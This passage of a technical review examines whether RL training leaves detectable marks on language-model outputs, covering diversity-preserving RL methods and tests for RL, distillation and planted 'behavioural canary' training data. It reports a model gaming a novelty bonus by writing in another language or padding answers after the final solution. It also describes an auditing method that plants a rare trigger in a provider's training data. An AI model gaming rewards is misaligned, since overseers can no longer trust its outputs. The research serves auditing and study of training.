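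Sinha and colleagues tested inverse scaling on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known list of valid solutions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the share of valid solutions that the trained model found from 16 to 44 per cent for problems about cause and effect, from 32 to 90 for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10 to 61 for logical rules, averaged over five runs. The researchers do not give results for the model before RL, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from preserving the model's original variety rather than adding to it. The method also needs enough samples to estimate each answer's frequency. With only four answers per group, it found 18 per cent of the solutions to the cause-and-effect problems.

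The curiosity bonus had the smallest effect. Sun and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and sampled ten summaries of each post. Ordinary RLHF greatly reduced variety compared with SFT. The bonus recovered 8 to 51 per cent of the lost variety in wording (measured by distinct n-grams) but only 6 to 18 per cent of that in meaning (measured by embeddings). Reward-model scores matched or slightly exceeded those from ordinary RLHF.

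### Marks that these methods do not target

When four sampled answers all differ in meaning, each has a diversity score of 1 and Darling's rewards are the same as in ordinary RL. If the reward model favours long answers, bold text or confident wording, training can still push the model towards them. The model would then produce answers that differ in meaning but share the favoured style.

Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this for length. They report win rates with and without an adjustment for length. For the 8B starting model, the two rates are almost the same, at 31.9 and 32.6 per cent. After GRPO, the unadjusted rate is 8.3 points higher than the adjusted one, and after Darling it is 10.2 points higher. The gap probably widened because both kinds of RL made answers longer, but the researchers do not report average lengths.

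The paper's printed examples fit this explanation. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says no reasoning is needed. The 70B starting model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it names three different shops in four answers and adds a sales pitch of about 30 words or more each time. The paper prints no answer from ordinary GRPO for comparison, so the reward model alone might have caused the extra text.

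The examples also suggest that favoured phrases survive. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the starting model chose 53 every time, while the Darling model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53. But the phrase "cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator" appeared in three of Darling's four answers as the supposed source of the number. Four hand-picked answers can't establish how common the phrase is, and nobody has systematically compared favoured words before and after this kind of training. Darling scored slightly higher than the starting model on a general count of distinct four-word sequences, but a single repeated phrase could easily go unnoticed in such an average.

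The effect on formatting is also unmeasured. Chen and colleagues point out that a check for a boxed answer rewards the model for presenting its answer in the expected form as well as for getting it right. BBG keeps that check, so it should still push the model towards a standard layout on the problems it trains on.

The studies of these methods report no calibration results, but in theory the methods should affect calibration differently. If one answer to a question is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, ordinary RL favours always giving the first. Idealised inverse scaling would instead lead the model to give the two answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, which is perfect calibration.

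The practical algorithm may lose this benefit on questions with only one correct answer. For these questions, inverse scaling multiplies every non-zero reward in the group by the same number. Standard GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the multiplication, so the method would behave like ordinary GRPO.

Darling's mathematics classifier compares solution strategies, so a model can get a high diversity score by reaching the same final answer in four ways. The model could vary its reasoning while its final answers still agree more often than its accuracy warrants. None of the diversity-preserving methods corrects a reward model's preference for confident wording. Rewards that score stated confidence directly can correct this preference, but they do not restore variety.

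Guessing should also persist. If "I don't know" earns zero reward, it still earns zero when the reward is multiplied by a diversity score or divided by a frequency. BBG might even encourage guessing, because when all eight sampled answers to a problem are wrong, it lowers the probability of each one, including any "I don't know". This too is an inference from the objectives.

### Marks that a diversity bonus may leave

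A bonus for variety is itself a reward that a model can exploit. Li and colleagues tested a version of their method that counted four-token sequences found in no other answer to the same prompt. In mathematics, the model often earned this bonus by writing in another language or by commenting on the problem after the final answer. After solving one geometry problem, for example, the model described what it had learned and how hard the question was. This version's average pass@1 was 22.5 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for ordinary GRPO.

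Irrelevant but varied text after a correct answer would be a fairly specific mark of a crude bonus for new wording, since few people write that way and a check of the answer alone does not reward it. Darling's classifier ignores superficial differences, and the researchers do not report the same problem with it.

A diversity bonus may also restore variety only at the level it measures. In Sinha and colleagues' grid world, inverse scaling kept both equally rewarded destinations in use, but the model still settled on a few paths to each. Similarly, a language model might give a wide range of final answers but reach each one by nearly the same argument every time. A tester could check for this by measuring the variety of final answers separately from the variety of reasoning behind each one.

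A mismatch between variety in wording and variety in meaning is weaker evidence, because it can occur without a bonus. On a set of general instructions, three of Sun and colleagues' four curiosity-trained models used more varied wording than the SFT models, but all four were less varied in meaning. One of the models showed the same mismatch after ordinary RLHF, as did the finished Olmo 3 Think model on stories.

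Greater variety than in the base model's answers could also be a mark. Inverse scaling should make equally good answers equally probable, whereas a model trained only to imitate ordinary text would favour the more familiar ones. An unusually even spread of valid answers might therefore suggest inverse scaling, but fine-tuning on a balanced set of examples could produce the same result.

### Supervised fine-tuning that keeps variety

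SFT can also produce more variety than the base model. Klypa and Cherednichenko designed a loss called TOFU that combines two existing alternatives to cross-entropy, one that emphasises poorly predicted examples and one meant to reduce forgetting. For the correct next token, the loss is

L = −g(p) · β · log p_β,

where p is the model's probability for the token and p_β is the same probability after sampling temperature has been lowered to β, a number below 1. The weight g(p) is largest for tokens that the model finds fairly unlikely. Fitting p_β to the data leaves the model less concentrated when sampled normally.

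The table shows results averaged over six models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Self-BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the wording of different answers overlaps, so lower values mean more variety. A language model scored quality from 0 to 5. The fourth row shows results for an earlier loss designed to trade quality for variety.

| Training | Stories, overlap | Stories, quality | Short instructions, overlap | Short instructions, quality |
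|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 3.4 | 16 | 3.6 |
| SFT with cross-entropy | 23 | 4.6 | 44 | 4.1 |
| SFT with TOFU | 12 | 4.4 | 21 | 4.0 |
| SFT with λ-PR | 4 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.2 |

TOFU kept most of the quality gained from SFT and avoided most of the loss of variety. The λ-PR models were far more varied than the base models, but their answers were poor. RL with a diversity bonus is therefore not the only training method that can make a model more varied than its base model, although a developer would have little reason to release a model as bad as the λ-PR ones.

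The choice of SFT loss also changed how much models gained from repeated attempts. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88 per cent of problems at least once when trained with TOFU, compared with 82 per cent when trained with cross-entropy, but its average success rate was 47 per cent with TOFU and 60 per cent with cross-entropy. Relative to the TOFU model, the cross-entropy model showed the pattern familiar from RL, a higher first-attempt success rate and a smaller gain from later attempts, although neither model had RL in this experiment.

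TOFU may also weaken the contrast in calibration because, unlike cross-entropy, its extra weighting means it is not a proper scoring rule. The flatter distribution might make a model underconfident, but the researchers did not test this.

### An accident of the recipe or a consequence of reward

One view of these results is that the supposed fingerprint of RL came from a common training recipe rather than from RL itself. Another is that any reward must shift the model's output distribution somewhere, so a different recipe would just leave a mark elsewhere.

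The second view is correct about the shift. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a model's average reward can rise by 10 percentage points only if at least 10 per cent of its probability moves from wrong answers to right ones. But the right answers need not become less varied. BBG raised pass@1 on the MinervaMath benchmark from 24 to 37 per cent and left pass@256 at 81 per cent. SFT on correct examples can move probability in the same direction, so the necessary part of the shift is weak evidence of which training method was used.

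For low variety and crossing pass@k curves, the evidence favours the first view. BBG and early stopping offer the clearest support because they add no reward for variety that could leave a new mark. Darling offers less clear support because it replaces one reward with another, which can create new habits, as the four-token bonus shows. Length, formatting and favoured words depend more on what the reward model scores highly. There is little reason to expect a diversity bonus to remove these marks unless a developer corrects the reward model.

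How much this matters to an outsider depends on how many developers adopt such methods. In a hypothetical population, low variety appears in 90 per cent of RL models and 60 per cent of SFT models, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If half of the RL developers adopt a method that reduces their rate to 20 per cent, the overall rate among RL models falls to 55 per cent. The ratio falls to 0.92, which makes low variety very slight evidence against RL. If half of the SFT developers also reduce their rate to 20 per cent, the ratio rises to about 1.4.

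## Tests that work from a model's outputs

There seems to be no published classifier that can tell from an unknown model's outputs whether it was trained with RL or only with SFT. The nearest methods estimate whether particular data went into a model's training, and they assume that the tester already knows what kind of training it was.

### Problems used in RL training

Tao and colleagues designed Self-Critique to find benchmark problems that had leaked into a model's RL training. They reasoned that a model rewarded repeatedly for one solution to a problem will struggle to solve that problem in any other way. The test has three steps:

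1. The model solves the problem, always taking its most likely token, and the tester records the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step.
2. The tester shows the model its own answer, asks for a solution that follows a different path, and records the entropies again.
3. The tester calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of entropies and multiplies it by the shorter answer's length divided by the longer one's.

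If the cosine similarity is 0.9 and the answers have 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.72. A high score suggests that the model trained on the problem.

To check the method, the team trained models on half of a set of test problems and measured how well the scores separated that half from the rest. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). The curve plots the share of seen problems that a test catches against the share of unseen problems that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random seen problem scores higher than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three seen problems score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unseen ones score 0.8 and 0.3, the seen problem scores higher in four of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.67.

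Self-Critique's AUC averaged 0.70 for one 7B model and 0.64 for another over four benchmarks. If the scores for seen and unseen problems follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.70 means a threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of unseen problems correctly flags only about 29 per cent of seen ones. The estimates are also imprecise. Two of the benchmarks had 30 problems each. On a logic benchmark with 100 problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first model was 0.56 to 0.76.

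The method had an AUC of 0.62 both on models trained with PPO and on models trained with DPO. A positive result therefore can't distinguish RL from DPO, which involves no sampling during training.

Self-Critique needs token probabilities. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, developed a test that needs only text. They had trained a Qwen base model with RLVR and found that its solutions to the same problem increasingly shared fragments of mathematical reasoning, especially for problems it had trained on. Between steps 50 and 200, the number of fragments that recurred in at least half of the solutions rose from 856 to 4,673 for training problems and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones.

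Min-kNN Distance measures how similar a model's solutions to a problem are. The tester samples 32 solutions and calculates the edit distance between every pair. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one solution into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The tester then takes each solution's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest to get the score. A low score suggests that the problem was in the RL data. Over eight models, the AUC averaged 0.70. Rewording the problems made almost no difference.

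The same study retested Self-Critique, with much worse results. On two models and two logic benchmarks that both teams used, Self-Critique's AUC was 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 in the original paper. Each team trained its own copies of the models, so differences between training runs may explain the gap. If they do, the method would be of little use on an unknown model.

Min-kNN Distance has a different weakness, which is that answers to harder problems may vary more whether or not a model has trained on them. This could have affected the results for the four publicly released models in the test, because their seen problems came from their training sets and their unseen ones from competitions and other benchmarks. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.72 on these models but averaged only 0.53 on the other four, whose seen and unseen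 problems were of the same kind. This suggests that the released models' seen and unseen problems differed in more than whether they were used in RL. Min-kNN Distance's average AUC dropped less, from 0.72 on the released models to 0.68 on the others.

Weak evidence about single problems can be combined to show that suspected and unseen problems differ as groups. If the scores are bell-shaped and the AUC is 0.70, the two group averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart. With 300 independent problems in each group, that gap is about nine times its standard error, so a tester could be almost certain that the groups differ. A difference in difficulty could produce the same gap, so the unseen problems would need to match the suspected ones closely.

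### Problems learned by imitation

Min-kNN Distance also worked on OpenR1-Distill-7B, a student fine-tuned on an RL-trained teacher's reasoning, where it distinguished the problems used for distillation from others with an AUC of 0.76. Zhang, Yue and colleagues suggest that the teacher's narrow reasoning partly carries over to the student. A tester who assumed that only RL makes solutions converge would have misclassified this student as RL-trained.

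Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, built a test for such students. They fine-tuned models on 80 per cent of a set of questions with worked solutions, then tried to distinguish those questions from the remaining 20 per cent. Both groups came from the same dataset, so differences in difficulty or subject were unlikely to reveal which questions had been used for training.

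Their method, Token Probability Deviation, takes the first 300 tokens of the model's most likely answer and averages (1 − p)^0.6 over those whose probability p is below 1. A token at 0.99 contributes 0.06 and one at 0.5 contributes 0.66. A low score suggests that the question was in the training set, because SFT trains a student to reproduce particular text and so pushes the probabilities of its opening tokens close to 1. The effect was much weaker after 700 tokens, probably because the student's continuation by then depended more on what it had already written.

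The AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.92 across nine models. It was highest for students of Gemini and much lower for students of DeepSeek-R1. It also depended on the length of training, rising from 0.58 after three passes through the data to 0.86 after five for one 7B student of Gemini. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a model did not train on a question.

On the same nine models, Self-Critique's AUC was between 0.40 and 0.50, no better than guessing. Zhang, Choi and colleagues explain that RL narrows a model's reasoning to a few rewarded paths, while SFT raises the probability of specific tokens. A student may have nearly memorized one solution and still be able to produce a different one when asked.

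On OpenR1-Distill-7B, however, Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.65. The seen and unseen problems for that model did not come from a random split of one dataset, so the choice of problems may explain some of the apparent success of both tests on it.

In principle, a tester could run Self-Critique and Token Probability Deviation on the same problems and compare the results to guess how the model learned them. Researchers would first have to show that this works on models trained in both ways. The tester would also need problems that the developer had used. When Zhang, Choi and colleagues tested their method with a fixed threshold, they caught 82 per cent of the training questions and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, but they had set the threshold using 100 questions that they already knew were in or out of the training data.

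### Triggers planted in the training data

An auditor can avoid guessing which data a developer used by supplying some of it. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) uses this approach to check a provider's promise not to train on documents that users upload. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks questions about them, and gives better ratings to answers that include an odd string, such as a run of capital letters. If the provider's RL uses the ratings together with the documents, the model may learn to favour the string when the marker is present. The auditor later takes new documents, adds the marker to a copy of each, and measures how much the marker raises the log-probability of the string.

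To simulate dishonest and honest providers, the researchers trained 100 small models with RL for each of two datasets, 50 with the documents and 50 without. They planted the trigger in 1 per cent of the data. The AUC was about 0.76 on both datasets, meaning that a randomly chosen model trained on the documents scored higher than a randomly chosen model trained without them about three times in four. At a threshold that flagged at most 10 per cent of the honest models, the test flagged 67 per cent of the dishonest ones on one dataset and 60 per cent on the other.

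The first figure may be based on fewer than 50 models, because 67 per cent of 50 is not a whole number and an appendix that repeats the result gives 30 models per group. The figure's confidence interval runs from 33 to 77 per cent.

Even with these error rates, a positive result is weak evidence if few providers broke the promise. If half of all providers broke it, 87 per cent of flagged models would come from those providers, but if only 5 per cent did, the share would fall to 26 per cent.

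The reward had only a small effect on the models. On the first dataset, the marker raised the reward model's score for answers with the string by 0.48 on average, but it made the trained model only about 8 per cent more likely to produce the string. The GRPO runs used a KL weight of 0.04. At the optimum for that weight, the odds rule implies that a reward gap of 0.48 between two answers would multiply their odds by about 160,000. This rough comparison suggests that these short runs ended far from the optimum. When the researchers planted the trigger in only 0.1 per cent of the data, the effect disappeared.

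Every model in this experiment had RL, so the experiment did not directly test whether RL can be told from SFT, but one of the control tests suggests how an auditor might do that. The researchers also hid random strings in the documents without rewarding them, and the trained models did not learn these strings (AUC 0.54). SFT on conversations that include both rewarded and unrewarded strings might well teach both, so an auditor who planted both kinds could look for a model that had learned only the rewarded kind. Testing this would require adding a group of SFT models to the experiment. The method could be used only on models whose developers had trained on the auditor's conversations.

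| Test | What a positive result suggests | Access needed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | RL used this problem | Token probabilities | 0.64 and 0.70; 0.51 when another team tested it on eight models |
| Min-kNN Distance | RL used this problem | Text of 32 answers | 0.70 |
| Token Probability Deviation | Distillation used this question | Token probabilities | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Behavioural canaries | RL used the planted documents | Token probabilities and a chance to plant data | 0.76 |

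These AUCs measure how well each test separates two kinds of data or two sets of RL-trained models, not how well it separates RL-trained models from SFT models.

### Probes that need no base model

Some simpler probes measure how varied a model's outputs are in general, without needing candidate training data or a matching base model. One asks the model for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in many separate conversations. Every number should be equally likely, so the replies can be compared with a known standard. A hundred replies form 4,950 pairs. About 50 of these pairs would match if the model chose evenly, compared with 2,450 if it split its replies equally between two numbers.

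A model that fails this probe does not choose numbers evenly, but several kinds of training could be responsible. People have favourite numbers too, so a perfect imitator of human text would also fail. text-davinci-002 favoured 97, although OpenAI had not used RLHF on it. Passing also proves little, because an assistant that can run code may call a random-number generator.

Another test is to ask for a joke, a story or a shop many times and count how many answers differ in meaning, as NoveltyBench does. This is closer to what users notice, but there is no correct number of different jokes, and scores vary greatly between models for reasons unrelated to a particular RL run. In the Darling experiments, treating any NoveltyBench score below 4 as a sign of RL would have flagged the 70B starting model before that study's RL began, and cleared both models trained with Darling. The starting model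 had already been through other post-training, and we can't tell from the score whether an earlier reward, narrow examples or something else made it low.

The tester should start a new conversation for each request. A model that tells the same joke every time may still list ten different ones in a single reply, because the jokes it has already written are part of its input.

### An experiment that could answer the question

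To find out whether outputs reveal RL, researchers would need to treat each trained model as one data point, as Chen, Yuan and Kairouz did, and train many models whose histories they know. They could start from six families of base models and apply six training methods to each:

- SFT on answers written by people;
- distillation from an RL-trained teacher;
- DPO on human comparisons;
- RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons;
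- RLVR;
- RL with a method that preserves variety.

Ten runs of each combination would produce 360 models. The canary study trained 200 for its main results, so training 360 is feasible if the models are small. Repeated runs are needed because chance can determine which answer a model settles on. The number of runs also limits how low an error rate the researchers can claim. If a classifier raised no false alarms on the 60 models trained on human answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 5 per cent, or higher if models from one family tend to fail together.

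All six methods should use the same prompts, including some with answers that a program can check. Otherwise a classifier might recognise RLVR models by their skill at mathematics. The SFT data should contain several human answers to each prompt, because training on a single answer narrows a model whatever the loss function. The base models' pretraining data should contain as little model-written text as possible, so that the SFT group has no reward in its history.

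Tests should compare models that are equally accurate, because weak training leaves a weak fingerprint, as it did in the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models. Researchers could save each model at many points in training and compare versions that score equally well. This might pair an early version from one method with a late version from another, so they should also report results for the finished models.

Researchers should sample every model at several temperatures without giving the classifier the temperature. Otherwise, a classifier trained only on samples at temperature 1 might misclassify an SFT model sampled at 0.4 as an RL model. They should also measure length separately, because a classifier that relied on long answers would fail as soon as a developer added a length penalty.

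The test models must come from families the classifier has never seen. If Qwen models appeared in both the training and test groups, the classifier could learn how each method changes Qwen models specifically, such as how often Qwen2.5-Math writes Python. The researchers could train it on five families, test it on the sixth, and repeat until they have tested it on every family. They should hold out teachers in the same way, since the classifier might otherwise learn to recognise DeepSeek-R1's frequent use of "wait". Holding out one method of preserving variety would show whether the classifier works on a form of RL it was not trained on.

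The results should include separate error rates for whether the model itself was trained with RL and whether any model in its history was. Because distilled models copy traits from their teachers, a classifier could do well on the second question and still confuse distilled models with RL-trained ones, which an overall accuracy figure would hide. If the classifier worked on small models, the next step would be to try it on larger ones with published training histories, such as the 32B Olmo 3 models.

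### The cost of restricted access

The researchers could run the same experiment three times, first with token probabilities, then with text alone, and finally with text produced under system prompts that the classifier can't see. The rise in the error rate at each step would measure how much an outsider's lack of access weakens the test.

Self-Critique and Token Probability Deviation, as published, can't be used without token probabilities. Having probabilities for only the most likely tokens matters much less. Self-Critique's AUC on AIME 2025 fell only from 0.72 to 0.70 when Tao and colleagues used the top three tokens instead of the top 50. An auditor using canaries could replace the probabilities with repeated sampling, but the effect is so small that this would take a very large number of answers. If a model produced the string in 1 per cent of answers without the marker and 8 per cent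 more often with it (1.08 per cent of answers), the auditor would need roughly 250,000 answers under each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and more if the string were rarer.

Min-kNN Distance needs only text, but that text has to include the reasoning. If a provider shows only summaries of the reasoning, they may be similar even when the reasoning differs.

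Hidden system prompts can cause false alarms. Suppose a tester flags models whose answers vary little, and sets the threshold so that 10 per cent of SFT models fall below it. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve, and that a hidden instruction to be brief and neutral lowers them all by half a standard deviation. The share of SFT models flagged then rises to about 22 per cent. Taking more samples would not help, because the same hidden prompt would affect the extra answers.
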